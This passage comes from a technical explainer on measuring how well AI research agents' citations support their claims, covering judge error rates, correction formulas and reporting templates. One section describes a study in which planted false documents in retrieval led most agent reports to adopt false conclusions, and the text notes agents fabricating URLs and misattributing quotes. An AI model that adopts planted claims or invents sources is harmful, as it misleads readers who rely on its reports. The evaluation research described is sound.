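A larger audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), gives a much lower figure. It divides the Overviews it collected into 98,020 single-fact claims and reports that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them. Petrova (2026) reports this figure as "one in nine" in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*. In most cases the pages omitted the claim, so many of the unsupported claims could still be true. The audit also found that a source's quality had little to do with whether it supported the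 claim, so a link to a reputable site doesn't guarantee that the site contains the information.

Counting claims gives a lower failure rate than counting answers, because one unsupported claim is enough to make a whole answer less than fully supported. Let *u* be the share of claims without support and *k* the number of claims in an answer. If unsupported claims are spread at random:

share of answers with at least one unsupported claim = 1 − (1 − *u*)<sup>*k*</sup>

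If 11% of claims lack support and errors are independent, 30% of answers with three claims contain at least one unsupported claim, rising to 44% with five claims and 56% with seven. One audit could report that one claim in nine lacks support, and another that more than half of answers contain an unsupported claim, without contradicting each other. The rate per claim is more useful to someone taking a single fact from an Overview, and the rate per answer to someone relying on all of it.

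The choice of unit doesn't explain the whole difference, however. Oumi also counted claims and found that 33% lacked support, three times the rate in the larger audit. Oumi used deliberately difficult questions and checked only fragments of pages. It also judged whole sentences, which can contain several facts. By the same formula, if 11% of single facts failed, 30% of sentences with three facts each would fail, so judging whole sentences could by itself account for most of the gap.

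The formula also exaggerates the effect if unsupported claims cluster in certain answers. If Oumi's 33% of unsupported claims were spread randomly, only 14% of five-sentence answers would be fully supported. Oumi found that at least 39% of Overviews were fully supported, which suggests that they were very short or that the unsupported claims clustered in some of them.

### When the source is wrong

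A support test can't detect an error that the agent has copied accurately from its source. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how easily agents accept false sources. They gave the agents 100 research tasks and, for each task, added a document arguing for a false conclusion to the material the agents could retrieve, without publishing it on the web. They tested two open-source agents, each with three different models, and Gemini Deep Research.

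An average of 54.7% of reports adopted the false conclusion when one document was added to the search results, compared with none without it. Reports that only mentioned or rejected the conclusion did not count as adopting it. Placing the document lower in the search results made little difference, and adding more documents had no consistent effect.

Zhu, Li and colleagues had kept only documents that five models, including all three used in the open-source agents, identified as misleading when asked to check them. During a long research task, the same models often accepted the documents' conclusions anyway. Instructing the agents to verify their evidence made this less frequent, but neither that nor having another agent check the finished report eliminated the problem.

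The 54.7% figure covers only cases where an agent finds a convincing false document, so it doesn't measure how often that happens. It is also a share of reports rather than of claim–citation pairs. Still, if a report cites such a document to support the false conclusion, the citation could pass all three citation tests.

Errors in ordinary scientific papers can have the same effect. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked three AI tools to summarise 102 papers that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. One summary described the plume as a warm, moist layer, as several of the papers do. According to the 1968 paper that first described it, the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer. Expert reviewers caught the mistake, but a judge comparing the summary with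 one of the mistaken papers would have accepted it.

### Separate verdicts on the citation and the fact

An evaluation can score support and truth separately only if it uses different evidence for each. *DEER* lists "Claim Factuality" and "Citation Support" as separate measures, but its checker takes evidence from the pages the report cites. Both scores therefore depend on what those pages contain, and the hot-dog claim could score well on both.

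The same restriction leaves some claims unchecked. One of *DEER*'s examples is a passage about solar panels that ends with the claim that they can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. The checker skips this claim because it can't trace it to a source. Testing whether the claim is true would require searching for evidence elsewhere.

*CompareDR* does allow its judge to search elsewhere, but only to check the fact. The judge first gives a final verdict on the citation, using only the original source. It may then use additional sources for a separate verdict on the fact, but it may not use new evidence to "repair" the citation verdict. A review of vaccine trials could therefore establish the 91% efficacy figure, but the citation to the ophthalmology paper would still fail.

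However, there is no separate verdict for a page that the judge has read but that does not contain the claim. The judge would probably label both the ophthalmology paper and a paywalled article "insufficient material".

In one case in *CompareDR*, a report on removing alcohol from wine described a two-stage process in a spinning cone column, a type of distillation equipment, and gave its operating temperatures. The cited study was about GoLo, a different technology with no moving parts. Finding this mismatch lowered the report's evidence score from 4 to 3 out of 5. In another case, the score rose from 4 to 5 after official documentation confirmed a technical claim about the monitoring software Prometheus.

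These checks cover only selected claims, and *CompareDR* uses the results to adjust broader scores instead of publishing separate rates for support and truth. The judge also made errors, such as lowering some scores because a source was inaccessible, contrary to its instructions. The benchmark agreed with human preferences in 69 out of 80 comparisons, with or without the checks. The separate verdicts are still useful for diagnosing particular errors, since they show whether a sentence needs a better source or a correction.

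### How hard it is to establish the truth

Even specialists often fail to recognise false claims in research reports. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) recruited PhD-level experts to check reports in fields where they had published. The experts proposed the research questions and then chose the reports they felt most confident judging. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the claims to be checked. Of these 143, 120 contained planted errors, such as reversed causes or missing qualifications.

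The experts judged 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of them were planted errors. The published figures imply that the experts accepted between 33 and 56 of these errors. The other 23 claims counted as correct because their sources clearly supported them, so even this test of truth relied partly on source support.

The experts did much better when they had evidence to assess. In three further rounds, AI agents challenged existing verdicts and supplied reasons, and the experts decided whether to change them. Accuracy rose to 90.9%. Mistaken agents led the experts to replace a correct verdict with a wrong one for only 2.8% of the hidden claims. Some of the improvement may have come simply from looking at difficult claims again.

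Huang and colleagues also built an automatic checker, DeepFact-Eval, which searches for documents, asks detailed questions about each one, and searches again if it hasn't found enough evidence. The table compares it with other checkers that used the same model, GPT-4.1.

| Checker | Correct verdicts | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| FIRE, which relies on short search results | 58.5% | negligible |
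| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 |

At the highest price, checking a report with 200 claims would cost about $232. GPT-Researcher accepted nearly all the supported claims, but the evidence did not support a third of the claims it accepted. Huang and colleagues attribute such errors to accepting evidence that is on the right topic but does not support the claim. The comparison may favour DeepFact-Eval, because versions of it were among the agents that helped revise the benchmark's answers.

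*DeepFact* counts a claim as "supported" when the scientific literature as a whole supports it, rather than when the cited page does. This test comes closer to measuring truth, since a wider search can reveal that a source is outdated, disputed or selective. But it can't settle questions the literature doesn't address, and it may repeat an error that most papers share.

### Whether supported claims are more often true

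Amani and colleagues used chat histories donated by users to compare whether claims were supported with whether they were true. They split the answers into single claims and checked whether the pages that each chatbot had cited or found supported each claim. A language model with web search then scored each claim's factuality from 1 to 5. The table gives average scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

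| Chatbot | Supported by the citation next to the claim | No support found |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.47 (3.36–3.59) | 2.84 (2.71–2.97) |
| Grok | 4.40 (4.21–4.58) | 3.40 (3.25–3.52) |
| DeepSeek | 4.17 (4.08–4.25) | 3.92 (3.80–4.03) |
| Claude | 3.92 (3.56–4.30) | 3.31 (2.51–4.20) |

Supported claims scored higher than unsupported ones for every chatbot, although the intervals for Claude overlap. For ChatGPT, claims supported only by pages it had found but not cited scored 3.33, almost as high as those with a supporting citation. Having evidence in the search results seems to matter more than whether the chatbot links to it.

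The scores may overstate the connection between support and truth. The judge searched the web and could easily have found the same pages as the chatbot. It might therefore give a high score to a claim copied from a false page and a low score to a true claim that few websites mention. The judge's accuracy is also uncertain. In a separate check of 30 complete answers, Amani and colleagues found that a different judge's factuality scores came within one point of the typical human score only 67% of the time.

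Support from a source is useful evidence that a claim is true, but the strength of that evidence depends on the source. A county's traffic survey is stronger evidence than a blog post by someone the claim makes look good.

### Whether the model used the source it cites

A source can support a claim without being where the model got it. A model can write a sentence from memory and then find a page that supports it, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where a separate step added citations afterwards. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), whose work Al Kalbani and colleagues summarise, examined the inner workings of a model that answers from retrieved texts. They found that whether the model attaches a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

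Al Kalbani and colleagues found that a summary by NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads, attributed a quotation to a 2024 paper that doesn't contain it. The sentence appears word for word in a referee's comment on the manuscript. A support test would detect this error, but it wouldn't if the paper also contained the sentence.

For a reader checking one claim, it may not matter whether the agent took the claim from the cited page, since the page supports it either way. It matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the agent with new information. An evaluator could test this by changing the figure in a copy of the Kellmouth traffic survey from 12,000 to 15,000 and running the agent again on the altered copy. If the report still gives 12,000 and cites the survey, the agent probably isn't taking the number from its source.

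## Testing the judge that scores the citations

A support score is the share of claim–citation pairs that a judge accepts, so a stricter judge would give the same report a lower score. Evaluators check how strict a judge is and how often it errs by comparing its verdicts with gold labels, which are the verdicts of people who have read the same claims and sources.

### Five judges, one set of citations

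Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, had five judges check the same AI-written answers to scientific questions. Four open models wrote the answers, using either one of two published research systems, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, or a bare prompt. The judges' estimates of the share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Some of that range reflects differences between the systems, but the strictest judge's estimate was still three to six times the most lenient judge's.

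The rates from the three newer judges that Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello used on Gemini's video citations varied about as widely, and the two judges in Jeong's medical audit also gave different rates. If one study reports that 5% of citations are unsupported and another reports 15%, the difference may come from the judges rather than the quality of the citations.

### How to measure a judge's errors

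Two rates describe the errors of a judge that answers yes or no:

- Recall on supported pairs is the share of truly supported pairs that the judge accepts. A judge with low recall rejects good citations.
- Specificity is the share of truly unsupported pairs that the judge rejects. A judge with low specificity lets bad citations through.

This recall is a property of a judge, unlike citation recall, which is a property of a report.

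Goo and colleagues measured both rates on 208 claim-passage pairs from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims with human labels. The passage supported the claim in 137 pairs and did not in the other 71.

| Judge | Recall | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check citations | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| OpenScholar's own judge | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
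| RAGAS, an evaluation tool | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment model | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.16 |

DeBERTa-NLI rejected three-quarters of the good citations, and GPT-4o rejected more than half. AttrScore made the opposite error, accepting nearly half of the bad ones.

The last column, Cohen's kappa, measures agreement beyond chance. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected from two raters who give their verdicts independently, then:

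κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) ÷ (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

AttrScore accepted 75% of the pairs, and people had labelled 66% as supported. They would agree on about 57.9% of pairs by chance, but they agreed on 77.4%, which gives a kappa of 0.195 ÷ 0.421, or 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors, however. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.31, and about 74 of its roughly 80 errors were rejections of good citations.

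The strict judges are not necessarily better at telling good citations from bad. Three of the judges also score how likely support is, so Goo and colleagues could estimate how often a randomly chosen supported pair scores higher than an unsupported one. The estimates were 88% for AttrScore, 90% for DeBERTa-NLI and 87% for GPT-4o, with overlapping margins of error. These judges mainly differ in the score at which they count a citation as supported. The wording of the prompt can also shift that threshold. On 802 other SciFact pairs, switching from one prompt to another lowered AttrScore's recall from 0.94 to 0.87 and raised its specificity from 0.48 to 0.72.

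### Agreement on which citations to flag

Two judges can agree on most pairs and still flag mostly different citations. Suppose each flags 10 of 100 pairs as unsupported, with 3 in common. Both flag 3 pairs and both accept 83, so they agree on 86% of the pairs. Agreement on the flags alone, known as negative-specific agreement, is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags:

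2 × 3 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.30

The same calculation for the accepted pairs gives 2 × 83 ÷ (90 + 90), or 0.92.

Goo and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern when they compared three of their judges on 300 cited sentences. Agreement was 0.90 to 0.96 on supported citations but only 0.27 to 0.30 on flags. The estimates for flags are imprecise because there were few of them, and for one pair of judges the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.50. Even at 0.50, half of the flags would not be shared.

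Kappa is harder to interpret here because it depends on how common each verdict is. In the example above, the judges would agree on 82% of pairs by chance, so kappa is only 0.22. If each judge flagged 50 pairs and they still agreed on 86%, kappa would be 0.72. Agreement on flags is more useful than kappa for an editor who plans to reread only the flagged citations.

A majority vote among the judges would produce a single list of flags, but checking whether that list is right would require gold labels.

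### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If the judge's recall and specificity are known, the evaluator can estimate the true support rate from the observed one. The judge accepts some supported pairs correctly and some unsupported pairs by mistake:

observed = true × recall + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Take a report in which 90% of citations are good, and a judge with a recall of 0.46 and a specificity of 0.92, like GPT-4o on SciFact. The observed rate is 0.9 × 0.46 + 0.1 × 0.08, or 42.2%. A very good report would look worse than a coin toss. Rearranging the equation recovers the true rate:

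true = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Here that is 0.342 ÷ 0.38, or 90%. The formula dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language model judges.

A lenient judge, by contrast, inflates the scores of poor reports the most. With a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.54, a true rate of 90% appears as 86%, but a true rate of 50% appears as 68%. Both kinds of judge also make systems look more alike than they are, because the observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by (recall + specificity − 1). With the strict judge, a true gap of 10 percentage points shrinks to 3.8.

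The correction adds uncertainty because recall and specificity are estimates. If GPT-4o's rates come from 137 supported and 71 unsupported pairs, the corrected figure of 90% has a margin of error of roughly 20 points, no matter how many citations the judge scores.

An evaluator with a limited number of human labels might do better to estimate the rate directly from them than to use them to correct a judge. Lee and colleagues derive when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than people labelling a random sample of the same size. If the judge's recall and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. If both are 90%, the judge helps only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the five judges in the SciFact test would meet the condition at any true rate. A judge can still be useful for finding citations for people to check, and newer models may meet the condition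 on easier material.

### When the judge's error rates change

Lee and colleagues show that the correction works even if the new reports have a different support rate from the labelled pairs. But it assumes that the judge's recall and specificity stay the same, and these may change with the subject, the length of the source or the system's writing style.

Goo and colleagues' figures show how large the change can be. GPT-4o accepted 93.3% of the 300 cited sentences, but a judge with a recall of 0.46 and a specificity of 0.92 could accept at most 46% of any set. The formula therefore gives impossible true support rates of 226% for GPT-4o, 361% for DeBERTa-NLI and 114% for AttrScore. The judges must have accepted a much larger share of the good citations in the AI-written answers than in SciFact, perhaps because those answers kept closer to the wording of their sources.

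This also weakens Goo and colleagues' conclusion that most of the rise from 3% to 18% comes from strict judges rejecting good citations. That explanation is plausible, but SciFact's error rates can't show how much of the rise it accounts for, and nobody labelled the AI-written answers by hand.

Comparisons between systems are especially prone to error because the judge's accuracy can differ from one system to another. Suppose a judge has a specificity of 0.9 for two agents, but a recall of 0.9 for agent A, which copies its sources' wording, and 0.7 for agent B, which paraphrases. If 70% of A's citations and 80% of B's are good, the observed rates are 66% and 58%. Correcting both with the error rates measured on A gives 70% and 60%, so B appears to be 10 points worse than A when it is actually 10 points better.

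*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data, on answers to biology exam questions. For one judge, recall + specificity − 1 was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Applying the same correction to both models produced an estimate that favoured the wrong one with high confidence. Fiedler advises measuring the judge separately on each model's output before comparing the models. This requires much of the labelling that an automatic judge was supposed to save.

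### How often people and models agree

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison between a model judge and human judges. It used answers from 45 submissions to the 2024 retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The track tested systems that find passages and write cited answers from them. GPT-4o and trained NIST assessors each read a sentence and the first passage it cited, then judged whether the passage gave the sentence full, partial or no support.

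GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on 56% of the 6,742 pairs that the assessors labelled without help. The published totals imply a kappa of about 0.33. The assessors chose "no support" for 35% of pairs and GPT-4o for 18%. When only full support counts as supported, GPT-4o had a recall of about 75% and a specificity of about 73%. In the SciFact test its recall was 46% and its specificity 92%, so it was more lenient here. The two studies used different prompts and different material, so a judge's error rates can't be inferred from the model alone.

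On another 4,165 pairs, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The topics were different, but some of the rise probably came from assessors deferring to GPT-4o, so gold labels should come from people who haven't seen the judge's label.

GPT-4o and the assessors agreed much more closely on whole systems. Their rankings had a Kendall correlation above 0.79, so they put roughly nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. Errors on single citations partly cancel out when scores are averaged, so a judge can be accurate enough to rank systems but still unreliable for identifying which citations in a report are bad.

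The human labels contain errors too. Thakur and colleagues had another person reread 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed. Among the pairs the assessors labelled without help, this reader sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. Some assessors missed a statement in the middle of a passage or seemed to rely on their own knowledge. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or labelled a passage as partial support when it was only on the same theme. The sample contains only disputed pairs, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o is more accurate overall. But if the extra reader was always right, the assessors mislabelled roughly 30% of all the pairs.

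A second model, Llama 3.1, agreed with GPT-4o far more often than the extra reader did. Two models can share biases, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with a person.

The 2025 track kept the three-level scale and the limit of one passage per sentence (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). It used GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, as the automatic judge alongside NIST's assessors. Neither track tests whether a judge can combine several sources when assessing support for one claim.

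*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) tested the judge that scores long answers in *AstaBench*. Fifteen researchers checked 80 claims from AI-written reports against the cited excerpts. The judge agreed with them on whether the citations fully supported the claim in 69% of cases, and it agreed on 75% of individual citations. In 85% of the disagreements about claims, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. That is about 21 claims, compared with about 4 that only the researcher accepted, so the share of claims the judge counts as supported would be more than 20 percentage points above the researchers' share.

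Some of the disagreement came from unclear claims. Agreement rose to 75% on claims and 81% on citations when reports by Elicit, a commercial research tool, were excluded. Annotators' expertise also affected agreement. In a separate test, annotators compared pairs of reports on how well citations supported their claims. They agreed with the judge on 63% of comparisons for questions near their own field, but on 53% for questions they had written about their own research. Hwang and colleagues suggest that specialists expect more support for a claim. The groups were small, but the result suggests that gold labels from non-specialists may be too generous.

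### Choosing the pairs that people label

Judges do better on easier tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' study of quotes from medical guidelines, the judge compared each claim with a short quote, and two people labelled 70 of these claim-quote pairs. Kappa was between 0.81 and 0.86, both between the judge and each person and between the two people. Those values wouldn't carry over to a judge that has to search a 60-page report.

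An automatic judge can disagree with human annotators even when the annotators agree with each other. *GANDR* (2026) describes a system for writing and checking legal answers that sorts claims into four classes of support. Two annotators with legal training reached a kappa of 0.85 with each other, but the system's automatic checker reached only 0.28 against the labels they agreed on. Often the checker and the annotators both found that a claim lacked full support but gave it different labels. The checker's "miscited" label was correct for only 15 of 35 claims.

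The choice of pairs can also make a judge look better than it is. Because unsupported citations are often rare, studies tend to pick similar numbers of flagged and accepted pairs for people to label. Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 citations, and people check 50 flagged and 50 accepted ones. They find that 45 of the flagged citations and 1 of the accepted ones are unsupported, so the judge caught 45 of the 46 unsupported citations in the sample, or 98%. But each accepted citation in the sample represents 190 citations in the full set, while each flagged one represents only 10. Across all 10,000, the judge caught about 450 unsupported citations and missed about 190, which means it caught about 70% of them.

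Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello balanced their samples in this way, using the verdicts of one judge, Gemini 3 Flash. One annotator found 46 unsupported claims in a sample of 101, and Gemini had missed none of them. This is encouraging, but the share missed across the whole audit could be much higher. Evaluators can correct for the balancing by weighting each labelled pair by the number of pairs it represents.

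### The calibration behind the Fact Check scores

Onweller and colleagues say that they calibrated their Fact Check judge through "manual review of 50–100 LLM judgments". They don't name the judge model or report agreement, recall or specificity. They also don't say how many people reviewed the judgments, or whether the reviewers saw each judgment before forming their own view. If they adjusted the judge's instructions during the review, they would have needed fresh pairs to test the revised judge. Goo and colleagues used 802 additional SciFact pairs for this purpose.

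Even a well-run check of this size would leave much uncertainty. If half of 100 pairs were supported and the judge accepted 45 of those 50, its recall would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 96%. Splitting the sample among 14 models would leave about seven pairs for each, too few to tell whether the judge was equally accurate for all of them. By comparison, *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in AI search, had three people label 200 samples for each of its five classification tasks. It reports kappas of 0.79 to 0.88 between its judge and the majority label.

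The missing figures matter for the main result. GPT-5.4's score of 47.7% would correspond to a true support rate of about 40% if the judge had a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, but about 57% if it had a recall of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95.

A strict judge could explain only part of GPT-5.4's low score. The ceiling of about 62% for truncated pages also applies to citations wrongly rejected for any other reason, as long as the judge was no harsher on GPT-5.4's good citations than on Claude Opus 4.5's. Goo and colleagues warn that checking only the opening of a passage inflates the unsupported rate severalfold.

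A better test of the judge would therefore probably not change the broad finding that support is far lower than link validity and relevance. Small differences between models are less certain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 58.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 58.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%. A judge that was slightly stricter with one model's style could change their order.

### Setting a threshold with a known catch rate

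An imperfect judge can still offer a guarantee about how many bad citations it will catch. Goo and colleagues use a method called split conformal prediction, which chooses the cut-off from labelled examples:

1. Collect *n* pairs that people have labelled unsupported.
2. Have the judge score each pair for how likely support is, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose α, the share of bad citations that may slip through.
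4. Take the *k*-th score as the threshold, where *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. In new reports, flag every citation that scores at or below the threshold.

With *n* = 99 and α = 0.1, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th lowest score. A new bad citation's score could fall below all 99 scores, between two neighbouring ones, or above them all, which makes 100 possible positions. If the new citation resembles the labelled ones, each position is equally likely. Since 90 of the 100 are at or below the threshold, the chance of catching the citation is at least 90%. This holds for any distribution of scores, even if the judge is poor.

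The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of labelled pairs. With 99 pairs, the actual catch rate for a particular threshold will typically be within about three percentage points of 90%, but it can be lower. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many good citations the judge flags. A judge that flagged 90% of all citations at random could meet it.

The key assumption is exchangeability, which means that the labelled bad citations and the new ones could be swapped without anyone noticing a pattern. Goo and colleagues first used examples from QASA, a set of questions about research papers, pairing answers with the wrong passages from the same paper. These were easy to detect, and the judge gave them an average score of 0.20. The unsupported pairs in SciFact, whose passages are on the right topic, were harder and averaged 0.50. A threshold set to catch 90% of the QASA errors caught only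 37% of the SciFact errors (95% confidence interval 26% to 48%).

Raising the threshold restored the judge's catch rate to 90% on the harder errors, but the judge then flagged about 46% of the citations in the AI-written answers. At the original threshold, it had flagged between 2.5% and 6.1%, depending on the system. If 50 of 1,000 citations were bad, the judge would flag about 460 at the higher threshold, including 45 of the bad ones and about 415 false alarms for a person to clear. SciFact's errors are deliberately hard, so there would probably be fewer false alarms in practice.

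Goo and colleagues recommend recalibrating for a new system by labelling at least 200 of its flagged citations. But flagged citations have low scores by definition, so the sample would leave out the bad citations that the judge had missed, and the new threshold would be too low. A random sample of all citations would avoid this problem but require many more labels. If 5% of citations are bad, finding 99 of them would take about 2,000 labels.

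### Looking for a better source

Sometimes another passage that the agent retrieved supports a flagged claim, and only the link is wrong. Goo and colleagues' program looks for such a passage before it refers the claim to a person. It ranks the other retrieved passages with BM25, a standard search formula that gives higher scores for shared words, especially rare ones. The judge then checks the top passage. If the judge accepts it, the program moves the link to that passage and leaves the sentence unchanged. Otherwise, the program marks the citation as unverified.

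In one case, a model wrote that certain attacks are "used to identify sensitive information leakage" and cited a passage about training on sensitive data. BM25 found another passage describing an attack that reveals what a model has leaked, and the program moved the link there.

On 1,375 QASA questions with known supporting passages, BM25 ranked the right passage first 69% of the time, compared with 3% for a random choice. The best language model did so 76% of the time. Its advantage came from answers that shared few words with their source. In the quarter with the least overlap, it found 53% of the right passages, compared with 30% for BM25.

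BM25 can't distinguish a passage that supports a claim from one that contradicts it, because both use similar words. The second check is therefore essential, but it depends on the judge's accuracy. AttrScore, the judge in this program, accepted about half of the unsupported pairs in SciFact at its usual setting. A moved link could therefore pass the check and still be wrong, and scoring the repaired report with the same judge wouldn't reveal the error. In the AI-written answers, most of the claims that were rightly flagged had no supporting passage in the retrieved material, so moving the link could not repair them.

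## Combining and reporting the three scores

It is better to publish the scores for link validity, topical relevance and factual accuracy side by side, with the counts used to calculate them, than to average them. The average is a poor measure of how many citations a reader could rely on.

### One audit, several headline figures

In a hypothetical audit of 200 claim–citation pairs from ten reports, the link works for 190 pairs, the page is on topic for 170, and the page supports the claim for 100. For simplicity, every page that supports a claim in this example is also on topic.

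The scores are 95% for link validity, 85% for topical relevance and 50% for source support. They average 76.7%, even though half the citations don't support their claims. A second audit of 200 pairs might find 160 working links, 150 pages on topic and 150 that support the claim. Its scores of 80%, 75% and 75% have the same average, but readers could confirm 150 claims instead of 100.

Multiplying the scores is no better. For the first audit, 95% × 85% × 50% gives 40.4%, which is too low because a dead link reduces all three scores and so counts three times. The correct calculation uses conditional rates, each based only on the pairs that passed the previous test:

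- 190 of 200 links work, or 95%;
- 170 of the 190 working links lead to a page on the topic, or 89.5%;
- 100 of the 170 pages on the topic support the claim, or 58.8%.

The product of these rates is 50%, the share of pairs that pass all three tests. If an evaluator can publish only one number, it should be this one. A developer can also use the conditional rates to decide what to fix first. In this audit, repairing every dead link could make at most 10 more citations pass, while 70 citations lead to a page that is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim.

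### What to divide by

The same 100 supported pairs can produce several support rates. Dividing by all 200 pairs gives 50%. Excluding dead links gives 100 out of 190, or 52.6%, and also excluding pages on other topics gives 58.8%. A developer could publish any of these as "citation accuracy".

Excluding dead links from the support rate rewards an agent for inventing URLs, although it seems fair when a paywall or bot check blocks the page. If the agent had replaced 50 of the links that didn't support their claims with fabricated URLs, its support rate among working links would have risen to 100 out of 140, or 71.4%. Fabricated URLs should therefore count as failures, and stale or blocked pages as unverifiable.

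Suppose that 2 of the 10 failed links are fabricated, 3 are stale and 5 are blocked. The 8 stale or blocked pages can't be verified, so the true support rate is between 50%, if none of them support their claims, and 54%, if all of them do. This range can be much wider in practice. In an experiment by Rao and colleagues, 78.0% of GPT-5.1's links were live after it had checked them and 19.7% had an unknown status, so between 78.0% and 97.7% may have worked.

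Uncited claims also change the result. Suppose the 200 pairs contain 200 different claims, and the reports make another 100 factual claims with no citation. *ResearcherBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions from AI research, would give these reports 50% for "faithfulness", the share of cited claims that their sources support, and 67% for "groundedness", the share of all claims that have a citation. Zhu and colleagues propose scoring uncited claims that need a source as 0. Without partial credit, the reports would then get 100 out of 300, or 33%.

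A study that covers many reports also has to decide how to combine them. The formula for DeepResearch Bench's citation accuracy, as *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) sets it out, averages over reports:

citation accuracy = (1 ÷ *T*) × Σ (supported pairs in report *t* ÷ all pairs in report *t*)

Here *T* is the number of reports. If one report has 90 supported pairs out of 100 and another has 2 out of 10, this formula averages their rates and gives 55%. Pooling the citations gives 92 out of 110, or 84%. The pooled rate describes a citation picked at random, and the average describes a typical report.

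### A minimal template

For 100 supported pairs out of 200, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 57%. But that interval treats the pairs as independent, and citations in the same report often fail together because they come from the same searches. A common correction reduces the sample size:

effective number of pairs = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

In this formula, *n* is the number of pairs, *m* is the number of pairs per report, and ρ measures how similar the verdicts within a report are. With 20 pairs per report and a ρ of only 0.1, the 200 pairs carry as much information as 69 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 38% and 62%. Checking more reports narrows the interval more than checking extra citations in the same reports.

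The template below gives a reader enough to recalculate every rate in this example.

| Item | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Sample | 10 reports, 200 pairs |
| Links that opened | 190 (95%) |
| Links that failed | 2 fabricated, 3 stale, 5 blocked |
| Pages on topic | 170 (85%) |
| Full support | 100 (50%, 95% interval 38% to 62%) |
| Partial support | 40 |
| Page read, claim absent | 44 |
| Page contradicts the claim | 6 |
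| Unverifiable | 8 |
| Fabricated source | 2 |
| Factual claims with no citation | 100 |

The six rows just above the uncited claims add up to 200, so every pair is accounted for. An evaluator should also state the date of the check, the rule for pairing claims with links, how much of each page the judge read, and the judge's measured error rates. Others can use the error rates to correct the support score. Publishing the verdicts for each pair would let readers calculate the conditional rates themselves.

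*LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) reports some of these categories separately. Its judge opens each link, checks whether the start of the page is relevant, and then checks whether the page supports the claim. For market-analysis tasks, GPT-5's reports contained an average of 11.1 invalid links, 10.1 irrelevant links and 43.8 unsupported claims. The averages for Open Deep Research, an open-source system built on GPT-5, were 11.9, 11.6 and 68.4.

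These counts can't be turned into rates because the results don't include the number of citations checked. A longer report could have more errors because it has more citations. The counts also use different units. A dead link cited for ten claims adds one error, but a working, relevant page that supports none of those ten claims adds ten. An agent could therefore lower its error count by replacing the working page with a dead link.

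### Fourteen models on the same tests

Onweller and colleagues applied all three tests to 14 models. Each model ran a research agent with web search, under instructions that set a citation format and a minimum amount of searching. The questions came from DeepResearch Bench and from BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. The table shows nine of the models. The second column gives the share of questions for which a model produced valid citations, and the last column gives the unweighted average of the three scores.

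| Model | Cited reports | Link works | On topic | Support | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% | 78.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 75.2% |
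| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 74.4% |
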